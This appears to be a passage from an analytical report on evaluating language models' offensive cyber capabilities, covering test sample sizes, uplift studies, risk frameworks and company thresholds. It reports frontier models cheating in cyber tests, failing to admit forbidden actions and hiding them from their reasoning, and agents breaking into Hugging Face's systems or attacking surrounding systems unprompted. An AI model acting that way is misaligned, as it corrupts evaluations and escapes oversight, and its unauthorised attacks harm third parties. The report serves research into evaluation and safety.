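Six successes in ten give an interval of about 31% to 83%, and three in ten give about 11% to 60%. The wide overlap doesn't prove that the versions are equally good, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If both versions had a true success rate of 45% (the average of the two results), their scores would still differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time. An evaluator would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 60% and 30%.

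"Considerations for Evaluating Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Tasks" calls for thousands or even millions of test questions, and ten attempts at one network fall far short of that. AISI's samples also shrink as runs get longer. For some older models, it averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. Its results are therefore least precise at the large token budgets where models do best.

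Evaluators have to trade realism against volume because realistic tasks take a long time to build and run. But repeating a task is much cheaper than building another. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 42 runs would cost about $7,000. A government institute can probably afford this, and ten runs seem too few for a result that policymakers may rely on. Counting completed steps, as AISI does, also gets more information from each run.

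Even a thousand runs on "The Last Ones" would give little information about how a model would do on any other network, though they would give a very precise success rate for that one. Using many different small tasks would test a much wider variety of problems, but would leave out the planning that a long attack requires. A sensible compromise is to use many small tasks for breadth and several ranges for depth, with enough runs on each range to tell apart the models being compared.

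Evaluators can also divide their runs more efficiently. The software in AISI's *Optimal stopping* keeps testing where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable. This makes preregistration more important, because an evaluator who can stop at any time could stop when the score looks good.

### Models that break the rules

A model can also get a high score by breaking the rules of the test. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined for this behaviour tried to cheat in some cyber tests without being prompted to. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the scope of the task or forbidden by the rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

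AISI ran each of the five models 475 times, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably is not. All the rates are lower bounds, because AISI used another language model to detect the attempts and it may have missed some.

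AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. But NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes an earlier experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more. Five strong models from two companies are too few to settle the question.

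These rates count attempts to cheat, not how much cheating raised scores. AISI staff read the transcripts by hand for all of its published capability evaluations, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated successfully in the results it reported. Without such checks, cheating could distort scores substantially. If every attempt by GPT-5.4 had produced a flag it would not otherwise have found, its score would have been about 14 percentage points too high. For comparison, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were only about three points apart on AISI's expert-level tasks. NIST reports that when Scale AI, another evaluator, closed one loophole in its tests, models' performance fell by about 15%. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair, since a model that follows the rules may score lower than an equally able one that doesn't.

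Asking the models whether they took a forbidden action is not a reliable check, because they did not consistently report it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning is not enough either, since GPT-5.6 Sol's showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, according to The Decoder.

The fourteen recommendations do not cover this problem. The advice on contamination concerns answers that a model saw in training, and the advice on infrastructure concerns letting the model interact with a system, not keeping it within the rules. The omission is understandable, because most tests in early 2024 consisted of exam questions, which give a model few opportunities to cheat. Preregistration would help if the evaluator decided beforehand whether a run with a forbidden action counts as a failure, but someone would still have to find those runs. AISI's five models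 made 2,375 runs in total, and the thousands or millions of practical tasks hoped for in the white paper would produce far more transcripts than people could read.

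## What a capability score says about use and risk

Even when a score is precise and unaffected by cheating, an evaluator still has to work out what it means for the people relying on it. For example, a company wants to know how well its own staff will work with the model, and a government wants to know how much harm attackers could do with it. Two of the white paper's recommendations concern using a score to answer such questions.

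### Alone or with a person

The third recommendation is to decide whether to test a model alone or a person and a model working together. According to OODA Loop's summary, this choice greatly affects the kind of assessment needed. An evaluator can test a model alone by giving it a network and counting how often it breaks in. Testing a team requires recruiting people, because the result depends on what they ask, whether they notice wrong answers and what they could already do. The evaluator then measures human uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than without it.

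This is why Lau wanted evaluators to look at the larger system that contains a model, or the person the model helps. A model that finds most of the flaws in a program but raises ten false alarms for each real one may score well and still waste much of an analyst's time. AISI had a mild version of this problem with the code review of its cloud platform.

According to Carnegie Mellon University, the SEI researchers expected LLMs to support human operators, not to work autonomously. Evidence from 2024 supported this expectation. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Meta's Llama 3 models could carry out the stages of a ransomware attack on a Windows machine with known vulnerabilities. In 85 runs, the models were good at finding open network ports, but every attempt to exploit a flaw failed.

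The expectation was wrong about what models would be able to do, since GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy without human guidance. It has been more accurate about how people use models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that a human researcher normally directs an AI agent's search for vulnerabilities, points it at familiar parts of the program and stops it from following dead ends. Evaluators therefore need to test models both with and without human guidance.

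### How much models help people

Wan and colleagues also ran an early uplift study with volunteers from Meta. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger study, which AISI commissioned from RAND, a nonprofit research institution. RAND ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026.

| | Wan and colleagues | Aguirre and colleagues |
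|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking systems | 157 people, both novices and technical users |
| Models | Llama 3 405B | OpenAI o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Comparison | Everyone worked without the model, then with it on a different challenge | Half had AI access and half did not |
| Time | One hour for each stage | Eight hours |
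| Result for novices | 22% more phases completed with the model | 18 percentage points more completions of the easiest attack |
| Result for the more skilled | 6% fewer phases completed | 5 percentage points more completions of the easiest attack |

The Meta result was not statistically significant, and the study's design makes it hard to interpret. Everyone used the model in the second session, so they could apply what they had learned in the first hour. Some may have been short of time because the second session ran into their meetings, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers. These problems bias the result in different directions, so Wan and colleagues could have detected only a large effect. No novice completed every phase, even with the model.

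RAND avoided order effects by randomly assigning participants to separate groups. The participants worked on three end-to-end attack chains covering network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains provided very little evidence about how much AI helped.

Most of RAND's estimates were not statistically significant either. If half of the participants were novices, split evenly between the two groups, each group would have had about 39 novices, and the margin of error on the difference between them would be roughly 20 percentage points either way. An uplift of 18 points is large enough to worry about but could be due to chance in a trial of this size.

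The novices' gains were strongest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to keep going. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical users were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant. Because the comparison includes only people who finished, it would understate the time saved if AI helped slower people finish who would otherwise have given up.

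Half of the people with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much help people get from a model with its safeguards on. This is a reasonable way to evaluate the larger system, as Lau suggested, but an attacker using a model without those safeguards might get more help.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study, did find a statistically significant effect. In it, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those with AI help got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). Counting steps can reveal gains that counting only completed attacks would miss, but getting one step further does not amount to causing harm if the attack still fails.

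Some evidence also comes from a 72-hour contest held by Hack The Box, a platform for practising attacks. In it, 120 teams used AI agents under human oversight and 958 did not. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, which fits the pattern in RAND's trial. However, the teams chose whether to use agents, and people who know how to set one up may be better at hacking anyway.

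RAND's follow-up suggests that its trial was out of date almost as soon as it finished. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer. Using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process froze.

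Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. This is plausible, but they did not test it with novices. They also switched both from the 2025 models to newer ones and from chatbots to an agent, so nobody can tell how much each change mattered. The comparison shows that a test of people using a chatbot can badly underestimate what the same people could do with an agent. In the harder challenges, the person carrying out the model's suggestions may have been the weak point.

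### Why capability is only part of risk

The fourteenth recommendation is to make clear whether an evaluation measures capability or risk. To judge risk, an evaluator needs a threat model, a statement of who might attack what, how, with what resources and to what effect. A model that is excellent at SQL injection poses little extra danger to a company whose programs all use parameterized queries. It also adds little for attackers who already have a free tool that works equally well.

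Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two researchers at Cisco, go further in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* and argue that capability tests alone cannot show risk. They divide a risk assessment into three parts. Hazard identification names a specific way to misuse a model, frequency analysis estimates how often attackers will do it, and consequence analysis estimates the harm. A benchmark identifies a hazard and provides part of the frequency analysis, since attackers are more likely to use a model that works reliably.

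The rest of the frequency analysis is about the attackers, who are more likely to adopt a model if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many targets at once, requires little skill or helps them get past defences. The harm then depends on which attackers adopt it, whether it enables new kinds of attack and whether it enables people to attack who could not before.

Phishing, which means tricking people with fraudulent messages, looks like an ideal use for LLMs on all four counts. But the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and another organisation's count fell sharply when Freenom stopped giving away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited the number of attacks, though they acknowledge that attackers may just have been slow to adopt LLMs. The evidence for their inference is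 weak, because the figures count attacks without showing who wrote the messages. A gang that replaced its writers with ChatGPT would save money and leave the total unchanged.

Their case study covers attackers who use a chatbot as an assistant. They wrote 100 requests for help with common attack techniques, phrased neutrally as an attacker might to hide the purpose. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90–99% of these and gave correct answers to 33–55%. The same models complied with only 8–34% of the blunter requests in HarmBench, an existing safety test. A test that uses obviously malicious requests can therefore make safeguards look much stronger than they are.

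Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk from these models as moderate, though the case study's scores alone might suggest the models are dangerous. Their reason was that the chatbots sped up familiar techniques but did not greatly cut costs, allow attacks on a much larger scale or let complete novices carry out whole attacks. The rating seems fair for the models they tested. But they had no data on any of these points for their own case study, and their framework has no rule for combining the factors, so another assessor could use it and reach a different rating. Their requests also left out some stages of an attack, including getting into a network and moving between its machines.

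### What attackers have done since

Reports from later in 2025 make the moderate rating look out of date. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic investigated. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. The agent scanned for ways in, collected passwords, wrote malware and drafted the ransom notes.

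In the second, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group called GTG-1002 used AI to spy on targets that included technology companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic, the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work with little human oversight. The attackers in both cases used AI for reasons Lukošiūtė and Swanda had listed, to make up for a lack of skill in the first and to do most of the labour in the second, so their framework has held up better than their rating.

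These cases show that serious attackers use AI, but not how often. Anthropic can see how people use its own models and can report only the misuse it detects. Nobody knows how many similar attacks went unnoticed or how many would have happened without AI. A report covered by TechInformed, a technology news site, found that AI could help at several stages of an attack, but that nobody had reported a fully autonomous one. According to the report, this was partly because agents lost track of what they were doing and could not recover from simple errors.

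An incident at OpenAI has since made that distinction harder to draw. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that agents taking one of the company's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although no criminal or spy had asked them to. A threat model that considers only human attackers would not have covered this risk, even if it estimated their skills and motives carefully.

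### Thresholds as early warnings

Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves discuss a good reply to their argument. A developer has to decide how to release a model before anyone has seen what attackers will do with it, and data on frequency and harm won't exist until attacks have happened. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will find useful, so it makes sense to track many and treat a sharp rise as a warning.

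The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reports that capability thresholds are the most common kind of threshold in AI companies' cyber safety policies. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company applies more testing or stronger safeguards. The Forum's reason for using them is that capabilities are easier to measure than risks, and are a better guide to risk than the amount of computation used in training. It also acknowledges that companies have not settled how test scores translate into risk or how much help to an attacker counts as "significant".

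OpenAI has two such thresholds for cybersecurity, "High" and "Critical". In December 2025, it said a model is High if it can develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about), or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

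GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on capture-the-flag challenges, up from 27% for an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI judged that it did not reach the High threshold but expected a model to do so soon. The rise in scores still led the company to plan as if each new model might reach it. This is a sensible use of a capability score. The challenges were too unlike attacks on well-defended companies to settle whether the model was High, but they showed that little time was left to prepare.

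OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks and described its decision as a precaution. The precaution was reasonable given this uncertainty, because underestimating the model's ability could help attackers.

By September, OpenAI had stronger evidence and judged GPT-6 Astra to be Critical. It stopped using its old capture-the-flag test, which had become too easy for recent models. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected contamination because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one from memory. The company built a new test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did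 much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days during the test.

OpenAI also tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it broke into the official release. On the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control in less than 12 hours.

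Irregular's tests of Astra make its Critical rating less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", and a browser and an operating system may not count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI, which also sells the model, therefore had to use some judgement in rating it. Still, a model that can break into a current browser without expert help seems dangerous enough to justify the stronger safeguards.

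OpenAI used threat models as well as capability tests. Its scenarios included an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, it considered whether Astra reduced the skill, time, money or effort an attacker would need. It also considered harm Astra might cause on its own initiative.

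The company then delayed parts of Astra's development and release, limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities and trained it to refuse more requests. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. A capability score alone would show that Astra is the more capable model, but not that it was less likely to assist or attempt attacks in these tests.

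### Combining capability and risk

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, try to combine the two approaches. They argue that many companies' thresholds rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have weak links to evidence about real threats. They propose estimating risk with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain events with arrows showing how some events affect the probability of others.

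A small example shows how this works. Suppose that there is an 80% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack, and a 50% chance that a criminal group will use the model if it can. The group's attack succeeds 30% of the time with a capable model and 5% of the time otherwise. The chance that the group uses a capable model is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the overall chance of a successful attack is

0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15, or 15%.

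If a better test proves that the model is capable, the estimate rises only to 17.5%. If the test result stays the same but investigators learn that the group would certainly use a capable model, it rises to 25%. If safeguards reduce the chance of use to 10%, it falls to 7%. In this example, information about attackers and safeguards changes the estimate more than a more precise capability score does. An evaluator could multiply each probability by the expected damage to include the consequences.

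Jackson and colleagues apply the method to phishing, which they break down into measurable parts such as how convincing the messages are, how well attackers choose their targets and how well defences work. They do not propose a single threshold. Their approach lets people who disagree about a risk see which probability they disagree about, and update it when new evidence arrives.

The main difficulty is finding good data. Cyber ranges and uplift trials can help estimate what a model can do and how much it helps people, but we have much less data on how often attackers use AI and what difference it makes. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and threat analysts build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. Until such a database exists, figures on attackers' behaviour will mostly be expert guesses, and a precise-looking estimate of risk could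 be as misleading as a perfect exam score.
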